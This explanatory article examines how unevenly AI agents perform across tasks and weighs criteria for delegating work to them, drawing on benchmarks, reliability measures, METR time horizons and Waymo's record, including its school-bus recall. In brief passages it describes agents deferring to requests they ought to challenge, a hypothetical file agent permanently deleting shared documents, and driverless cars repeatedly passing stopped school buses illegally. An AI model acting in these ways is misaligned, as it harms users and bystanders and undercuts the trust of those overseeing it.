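# Uneven reliability of AI agents and the criteria for accepting it in delegated tasks

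## Uneven reliability and what delegation asks of an agent

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions and choosing most of them itself. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to book flights for a meeting in Lisbon will search, compare times with the user's calendar, fill in forms, run into an error, try something else and return with a booking. Agents already do a good deal of paid work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), most researchers at OpenAI in October 2026 had four or more agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

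The same agent can do expert work on one task and fail on another that looks similar or easier. People fail too, but an employer who has seen an accountant handle a merger can safely assume that she can add up a column of numbers. Similar inferences about agents are wrong often enough to raise the question of when anyone should give them work.

### Handing over a task

Delegating means giving an agent a task and some freedom over how to do it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how handing tasks to agents goes wrong, describes delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry something out. Agents have more discretion than earlier software had, because they work from vague and incomplete instructions in ordinary language and have to fill the gaps. For example, a user who asks for flights to Lisbon may not mention a budget or say whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable.

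*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), argues that delegating a job means dividing it up and also settling who holds authority, who answers for the result, where the limits of the role lie and how far to trust whoever does the work. The paper lists eleven ways in which tasks differ, and a few of them matter a great deal when the worker is unreliable. One is how bad a failure would be. Another is how hard the outcome is to check. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. A third is whether anyone can undo the result. For example, a user can discard a draft email but can't recall one that the agent has sent.

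Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind say that a delegator should match trust to what the worker can do, but no single level of trust fits an uneven agent. Users who judge the agent by its best work will be harmed by its failures on the tasks it does worst, while users who judge it by those failures will do a lot of work by hand that it could have done. Users also can't count on the agent to raise concerns. Tomašev and colleagues note that juniors in aviation and medicine sometimes keep quiet in front of a senior colleague, and suspect that agents biased towards agreeing and following instructions may likewise go ahead with requests they ought to challenge.

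How much reliability is enough depends on how large the loss from an undetected mistake is relative to the gain from a correct result. Suppose a correct result gains 1, an undetected mistake loses s, and nobody checks. Delegating a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p then gains p − (1 − p)s on average, which is positive only when p is above s/(1 + s). If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the agent needs to be right more than half the time. If a mistake loses nine times as much, the agent needs to be right more than 90% of the time, and at ninety-nine times, more than 99%. A 90% success rate is therefore fine for some work but would lead to heavy losses in other work, even if the agent were equally reliable at both.

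### What it means for reliability to be uneven

Uneven reliability, or jaggedness, means large differences in an agent's success rate between tasks that people consider similar or equally hard. An agent's skill profile, like a human worker's, is the list of its success rates across the tasks of a job.

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They ran an experiment with management consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside AI's reach and others, seemingly no harder, outside it. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solved complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026)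 documents the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

The examples change as models improve. VentureBeat, reporting on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, contrasted a Google system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with its 50.1% score at reading clocks, a task on which people score about 90%. By late 2026 the achievements were much larger and the failures rarer, but the contrast remained. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI, and revised fourteen others. That error is only mildly strange, since mathematicians make sign errors too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes an odder case, a prompt that asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam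 rising from them. Models capable of breakthroughs in mathematics still sometimes miscount them.

A miscounted mug is odder than a dropped sign when the model is compared with people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, build that comparison into their measure. They concede that no single person is equally good at everything, so they use the average of a human population as the baseline. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap extreme values, for instance at three standard deviations. The standard deviation of the resulting scores across tasks is the model's jaggedness index.

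In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scores 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, which gives it an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 above and 0.47 above, which gives it an index of 0.91. Two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. Under their definition, a model that is equally bad at everything gets an index of zero, so the index measures surprise more than quality. A model with the same weak spots as people also counts as smooth, because it fails where people would expect it to. The profile is more useful than the index to someone delegating a task, because it shows which tasks to keep back.

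### Between tasks, between wordings, between runs

An agent's results can vary in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The first is variation between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance is uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. This gap may overstate the unevenness in the strict sense, because monitoring a training run is arguably easier than writing serving code, and OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over. Even so, someone who knew only the overall success rate would expect too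 little of the agent on the monitoring and too much on the code.

Results also vary with how a task is worded. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school arithmetic problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days. Researchers at Apple added that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total, and changes like this made several models do dramatically worse. A person who can solve the original problem can nearly always solve it with the irrelevant remark added. For these models, which are now old, solving the original was poor evidence that they could solve the altered version.

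Finally, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software running it normally picks the word at random according to those probabilities. Two runs can therefore diverge at an early word and end in different answers. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each affecting the next, so its runs have many chances to diverge.

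If an agent fails because it can't do the task, the user should give the task to someone else. If it fails because of the prompt's wording, rephrasing may help, and if it fails only on some runs, trying again may be enough. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which is the case. To find out, someone has to run the same prompt several times, do the same with reworded versions, and count the failures for each.

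### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Researchers use two measures with nearly identical notation for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, so it measures what an agent can do. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which measures what the agent does dependably. For k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

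- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and makes four independent attempts, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, so pass@4, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 99.99%. The chance that all four succeed, pass^4, is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Which figure matters to a buyer depends on whether the buyer can pick out a successful attempt. A programmer with an automatic test can run the agent four times and keep a version that passes. A company whose agent answers four customers can't choose among the answers, because each customer receives only one.

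In practice testers don't know p and have to estimate it from a handful of runs. Kelly and colleagues run each prompt six times and calculate what would happen if they drew four of the six runs at random. If five of the six runs succeed, any four include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the fifteen ways to choose four runs avoid the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third.

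The formulas with p assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. If an agent always fails a task, both measures are zero and extra attempts don't help.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks of equal value each month and can delegate them to one of two agents. The even agent succeeds 90% of the time on each task. The uneven agent always succeeds on nine of the tasks and always fails on the tenth, say converting invoices in foreign currency. Both agents have an average success rate of 90%.

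| | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@4, averaged over the tasks | 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^4, averaged over the tasks | about 66% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten tasks come back right | about 35% | 0% |
| Chance that the nine other tasks come back right if the user does the invoices | about 39% | 100% |
| Average value of delegating all ten, at stakes s | 9 − s | 9 − s |

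A bookkeeper who knows both profiles will prefer the uneven agent. She can convert the invoices herself and delegate the other nine tasks without getting any mistakes. Those nine tasks are worth 9 to her, however harmful a mistake would be. Knowing the even agent's profile doesn't help her choose which tasks to delegate, because all of them are equally risky. She can delegate everything and expect 9 − s, but if a mistake does more than nine times as much harm as a success does good, she should delegate nothing.

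For a bookkeeper who knows only the advertised 90% success rate, the two agents have the same average value, so her choice depends on other considerations. If one mistake spoils the whole month's accounts, the even agent is better, because it delivers a clean set about a third of the time and the uneven agent never does. If she can see that a result is wrong, a second attempt with the even agent will usually correct it, while the uneven agent will fail on foreign invoices however often she retries. Her own mix of work also matters. If half of it is foreign invoices, the uneven agent's success rate drops to 50% and the even agent's stays at 90%. She could equally have hardly any foreign invoices, which would make the uneven agent close to perfect, but a cautious person may not want to take that risk. However, someone who can absorb one mistake a month but not two might reasonably choose the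 uneven agent, because it makes exactly one every month, while the even agent makes two or more in about one month in four.

So the same unevenness is an advantage to one user and a hazard to another, and the difference lies in what they know, a point that Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out in a formal economic model. Real profiles are messier than either of these, and finding out a profile takes time and some failures along the way. People who have to decide whether to hand work to an uneven agent have, broadly, five answers to choose from:

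1. Unevenness is acceptable when the agent's average results are at least as good as those of the person who would otherwise do the work.
2. It is acceptable only when the agent meets a minimum standard on every task in the job, however well it does on the others.
3. It is acceptable where someone can tell beforehand which tasks the agent will get wrong and keep those back.
4. It is acceptable where catching and repairing the agent's mistakes costs less than the agent saves.
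5. It is acceptable within a defined set of tasks for which an outside body has examined the agent and given it a licence, which that body can also take away.

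## The case for comparing average results with a human's

The simplest way to judge an uneven agent is by its overall results, as with any other way of getting work done. This means comparing its successes and failures across the whole job with those of the person who would otherwise do it, and using the agent if its total is at least as good. On this view, where the agent fails matters only because some failures do more harm than others.

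The main argument for comparing averages is that people are uneven too. A good driver may still read text messages at the wheel. Human error contributed to 88% of the collisions that British authorities recorded in 2020, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars. A cyclist is no better off because the driver who hit her made a familiar mistake. If a machine with strange weaknesses would injure fewer people than human drivers do, rejecting it for those weaknesses means that more people get hurt. The additional injuries are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which injuries the machine would have prevented.

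### Which human

The rule has to specify which human the agent is compared with. That could be the average worker, a competent worker, or whoever is available, though sometimes no one is available.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the phrase "jagged technological frontier", argues for comparing AI with the human help people can get in *The Best Available Human Standard* (2023), an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. His test is whether the best AI available to someone at a particular time and place would do better than the best human who could actually help them there. For example, an experienced co-founder would be more use to a would-be entrepreneur than an AI, but most people with an idea for a company can't find one. "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody," he writes of education, health care and mental health, though he thought that the AI of 2023 could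 not yet do any of them well or safely.

Even when no human help is available, using an agent can be worse than doing nothing. A patient without a doctor may be harmed by following bad advice to stop taking a medicine, so the losses from doing nothing need to be estimated separately. Institutions also partly control what human help is available. If a hospital cuts its night staff because it has an agent, the agent will become the best help available at night and will then pass Mollick's test.

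British law sets a more demanding standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making Britain's roads safer than they would be without these cars. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on whether self-driving cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

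In its draft principles of June 2026, the Department for Transport proposes to require only that self-driving cars be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It points out that this standard is already above the average, which includes people who are drunk or distracted. One reason it gives for not going higher is that a stricter standard would probably delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them.

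The British approach is only partly a comparison of averages. The department wants to assess behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards. It decided against a numerical target because early trials would be too small to show whether a car had met one. It also says that making roads safer overall should not leave any group of road users worse off, which is a step towards a minimum standard for each part of the job.

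Someone deciding whether to use an agent today should compare it with what would happen otherwise, as Mollick does. A regulator has more reason to use a competent worker as the benchmark, because its standard may last for years, and a standard based on average driving, for example, would include the habits of the worst drivers.

### Counting losses instead of errors

An agent that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still do more damage. Suppose each handles 1,000 insurance claims. The person gets 4% wrong, and each mistake costs 100 dollars. The agent gets 2% wrong, but a tenth of its mistakes cost 5,000 dollars each.

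| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes costing $100 | 40 | 18 |
| Mistakes costing $5,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Total mistakes | 40 | 20 |
| Total loss | $4,000 | $11,800 |

The agent makes half as many mistakes as the person but loses nearly three times as much money. The relevant average is therefore the loss per task, which is 4 dollars for the person and 11.80 for the agent. The agent might still be worth using if it did the work for at least 7.80 dollars less per claim. This reasoning works if the company pays for the mistakes itself. If its customers pay for them, the company keeps the savings, and an overall saving isn't enough to decide whether that is acceptable.

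Average losses are also much harder to measure than error rates. If two claims in every 1,000 go expensively wrong, a trial of 100 claims has about an 82% chance of including none of them. The agent would then look better than the person on both error rate and average loss. If it still made its 18 small mistakes per 1,000 claims, it could make at most 0.44 expensive ones without losing more than the person. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets that limit would take about 6,800 claims without a single expensive mistake. A buyer who tries an agent for a week will learn a fair amount about its ordinary errors but very little about the expensive ones that could make its average loss higher than a person's.

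### Driverless taxis

Automated driving provides the fullest real-world test of this view, because crash records for human drivers go back a long way and American regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. Its cars count as agents here because the passenger gives a destination and the software chooses the actions to reach it.

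The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crashes Waymo reported to the regulator with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The researchers adjusted the human figures for injury crashes that people never report and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with a suspected serious injury and with an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% rarer (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

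Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each driverless crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The researchers made no adjustment for crashes that human drivers fail to report. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

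Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Based on the differences Waymo publishes, its cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where average local drivers would have had about 58. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about thirteen injury crashes a week at its current mileage, so refusing to use them would lead to roughly that many more.

The size of the advantage depends partly on the human drivers. Waymo has similar rates of injury crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco, 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. But its rate is 71% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco, mainly because San Francisco's human drivers have more than three times as many of these crashes per mile. The human averages include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say the comparison is with how people drive, and that how well a person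 could drive is another legitimate question. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. But even if it were half the average driver's rate for injury crashes, Waymo's newest overall rate would still be about 64% lower.

The record is weaker on the rarest and worst losses. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have been in only about one over the same distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence of safer driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars lower the injury rate, which is still a benefit, but they don't make the driving any better.

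### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Starting in September 2025, Waymo cars stopped for these buses but then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo's recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus wrongly classified themselves as blocking it and moved off. Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. It knew of twelve citations and no collisions.

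The Austin school district had counted nineteen violations, about one and a half a week. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. In one case a student was still in the road. More violations followed the recall, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. On 9 November the regulator began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

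The evidence doesn't clearly show that people are far better at this part of driving. Austin issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its buses, and only 24 of them went to Waymo. But School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* calculates that one ordinary vehicle in 263 passed a bus illegally, compared with one in four of Austin's hundred or so Waymos. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a taxi is on the road for much of the day, and many of the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin may never meet one of the district's buses.

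In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a police official said that about 98% of people who received a violation did not receive a second. This doesn't prove that people learn from a ticket. Drivers are rarely caught, so most would avoid a second ticket even if they had learnt nothing from the first. The 2% repeat rate is about five times the share of ordinary vehicles that got a ticket in the first place.

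Human error also contributed to one of Waymo's failures. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

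Many licensed drivers illegally pass a school bus once, but hardly any would keep doing it after the police, the school district and the regulator had all told them to stop. A driver who got two dozen tickets in five months would have trouble keeping a licence.

Whether a good average excuses the failure depends on the decision. If the choice is between Waymo and human drivers for all of Austin's trips, the average probably does excuse it. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 57 fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles in the city than human drivers would have had. The illegal passes have hurt nobody so far, so they don't outweigh that benefit, although the death of one child would count for much more than a typical injury.

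Waymo had a third option, which was to repair the software, and a good average is no reason to leave an easy repair undone. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on a recall. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that, in announcing the plan, Waymo also cited a pedestrian injury crash rate one-twelfth that of human drivers.

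As a narrower option, the district asked Waymo to stay off the roads in the mornings and afternoons of school days, when children were using the buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo had already declined to suspend service in school districts by the time it announced the recall, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. An average over all driving can't show who was right. That requires comparing the crashes Waymo would prevent during those hours with the danger it would add around buses. Someone who judges agents by averages should therefore calculate them for the smallest parts of the work that can be delegated separately, because a strong record on most of the job can hide a part that a person should be doing.

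### Forgiving people more than machines

Another objection is that even a much better average won't be enough, because people forgive machines less than they forgive each other. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If one company drove every car and prevented three-quarters of those deaths, it would save 30,000 lives a year but still have to answer for 10,000 deaths. It would have to defend itself with a statistic against critics who could name the victims.

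Some evidence suggests that the public reacts this way. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down two driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Britain's Department for Transport cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that holding self-driving cars to a standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. In the department's own workshops, people moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average. These findings show that many people want machines to beat the average driver, but not that people would judge the same mistake more harshly if a machine made it.

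Defenders of averages reply that the objection describes how people react but doesn't justify a standard. If people would be angrier about 10,000 deaths than about 40,000, we should expect trouble, but that doesn't make 40,000 deaths preferable. This reply is sound for public safety. A business also has to count the reaction among its losses, because customers may leave after a chatbot gives them an absurd answer, even if it is rarely wrong.

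There may also be better reasons than instinct for some of the strictness. Several people who answered the British government's call for evidence thought the "careful and competent" standard was unambitious, given what the cars could do. A fault in shared software can also repeat across a whole fleet, while a bad habit is limited to one driver. Both are good reasons to demand faster repairs from Waymo than from a motorist, but weaker reasons to move its passengers into cars that crash more often.

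## The case for a minimum standard on every task

When AI agents are compared by their average performance, good work on some tasks can make up for bad work on others. Safety engineers don't usually allow this. An airline can't excuse a faulty altimeter by pointing to an excellent autopilot, because each system has to meet its own standard before the plane carries passengers. People who would treat AI agents the same way see dependability as separate from average ability, and they want an agent to meet a minimum standard on every task it will do alone.

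Part of the case for a minimum standard follows from the break-even rule, which says that delegating a task at stakes s is worthwhile only if the agent's success rate is above s/(1 + s). The rule applies to each task separately, so an agent whose success rate on refunds is below the threshold loses money on them, however good it is at seat changes. Someone who compares agents by their average success rates can accept this part of the case by splitting the job into small enough parts and comparing averages within each.

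Supporters of a minimum standard argue that one customer's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. If an agent wrongly cancels a passenger's booking, that passenger gets nothing from the thousands of bookings it handled well. Supporters also want more than a high success rate, because two agents with the same rate can fail in very different ways.

### Four parts of dependability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the fullest attempt to measure reliability in AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and industrial control judge whether a system is dependable. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the industrial standard IEC 61508 sets stricter failure targets for equipment whose failure would do more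 harm. They found the same four concerns in all these fields and turned them into twelve measures for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
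| | Resources | Whether they cost about the same time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Share kept when dates, field names or other formats change |
| | Prompt | Share kept when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
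| | Brier score | How close the confidence on each task was to the outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

"Safety" here means only that failures do limited damage. In one of the paper's examples, two file-management agents both succeed on 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames a folder. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, so nobody would choose it over the first.

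The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. That is a sound reason, but the same objection applies to averaging the other measures. An agent's perfect handling of server errors can offset its giving different answers to the same customer. The separate measures are therefore more useful than the overall score for setting a minimum.

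### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

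Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also used a model to write five new versions of every instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. In other runs they injected a fault into a fifth of tool calls, or changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Where they could, they switched off the random choice of words, but runs still diverged because of tiny rounding differences that depend on things like how busy the server is.

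The fifteen models date from March 2024 to May 2026. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the current scores, covers the same models and has no results yet for Claude Opus 4.8. All the agents it covers were therefore at least half a year old by December 2026.

Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's results for *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover two models released about four months apart, on the benchmark where reliability improved more.

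| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |

The failure rate fell by almost half here, and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by about 40%, so reliability nearly kept up when judged by what remained to fix. But the gap in outcome consistency shrank by only a sixth, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the tracker. Progress is also slow partly because most models already score close to 1 when tools fail or formats change, which leaves that part of the average little room to rise.

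Agents handled reworded requests less well than broken tools. The tracker's scores for reworded prompts range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the lowest-scoring model lost about a quarter of its successes when the wording changed.

Calibration improved clearly in the newer models, but discrimination didn't improve consistently. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100 and says it is 70% sure of every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 30 failures. The researchers measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5.

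Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80%, scores only 0.54 on discrimination across the two benchmarks. These scores are rough, especially on τ-bench, where an accurate agent has only a handful of failed tasks to compare. Still, anyone who plans to let an agent work alone and hand over the cases it doubts should test its discrimination, because even a well-calibrated agent may hand over the wrong ones.

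### An agent can be consistently wrong

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. The score is 0 at a success rate of 50% and 1 when all runs have the same result. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

The formula corrects a mistake in the preprint, which scored a task 0 unless all five of its runs agreed. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the preprint for general readers, therefore reported consistency scores that were too low, from 30% to 75%. The corrected scores in the tracker, which also include newer models, range from 55% to 87%.

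An agent that always fails also scores 1 for outcome consistency. The tracker's least accurate agent succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80, while GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of 71% over the two benchmarks, scores 0.71. A minimum for consistency is therefore of little use without a minimum success rate.

The two minimums can also give opposite results. The bookkeeper's even agent, which succeeds 90% of the time on every task, has a consistency score of 0.64. Her uneven agent, which always fails on foreign invoices and never on anything else, has the maximum score of 1. Rabanser and colleagues would prefer the uneven agent, since people can identify a fixed set of failures and guard against them. But it fails any minimum success rate applied to each of the ten tasks. If the bookkeeper handles the foreign invoices herself, the uneven agent meets both minimums. A minimum on every task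 therefore excludes uneven agents less often than it might seem to, provided that someone can change which tasks are delegated.

### Errors over long tasks

Long tasks require more reliability at each step because errors compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task correctly only 37% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks correctly, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

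If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. The chance is 50% when λt is 0.693, 80% when λt is 0.223 and 99% when λt is 0.010. So the longest task it can finish with 80% success is about 0.32 times as long as the longest it can finish with 50% success. For 99% success, the task can be only about one seventieth as long.

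METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task lengths like these by timing skilled people on tasks mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If an agent with a 12-hour horizon failed at a constant rate, it could do tasks of nearly four hours with 80% success, but only ten-minute tasks with 99% success and one-minute tasks with 99.9%.

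Newer models have gone beyond what METR's older tasks can measure, and METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours from those tasks unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

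A constant failure rate fits METR's data badly. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If failure depended only on task length, all six runs would have the same result on at most 7% of these tasks. The actual share was about two-thirds, so success depended much more on the particular task than on chance during the run.

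Length is also a poor guide to difficulty for shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose with length elsewhere. If agents instead failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, one that succeeded on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of half-hour ones.

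Both findings weaken the case for making an agent dependable by giving it shorter tasks. If some short tasks are beyond the agent, cutting the work into ten-minute pieces won't produce 99% success. When failure rates differ from task to task, the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 80% or 99% of the time are even shorter than a constant failure rate implies. The constant rate is still useful for showing that a 12-hour horizon does not mean 12 hours of dependable work.

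The horizons may be even shorter for real work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's horizons with internal data from two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's.

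### How much testing a minimum needs

If the minimum standard is an error rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester who sees about 3,000 independent trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the agent meets it. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total. For other minimums, the number of trials needed without a failure is about 3 divided by the permitted error rate, so 99% success takes about 300 trials and 99.999% takes about 300,000.

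These numbers apply to each kind of task separately, so a job with twenty kinds of task would need 60,000 flawless trials. The trials also have to be varied, because repeating one refund 3,000 times shows only that the agent can handle that refund. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a perfect score on the 26 tasks from τ-bench could still fail about one in nine similar tasks. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks.

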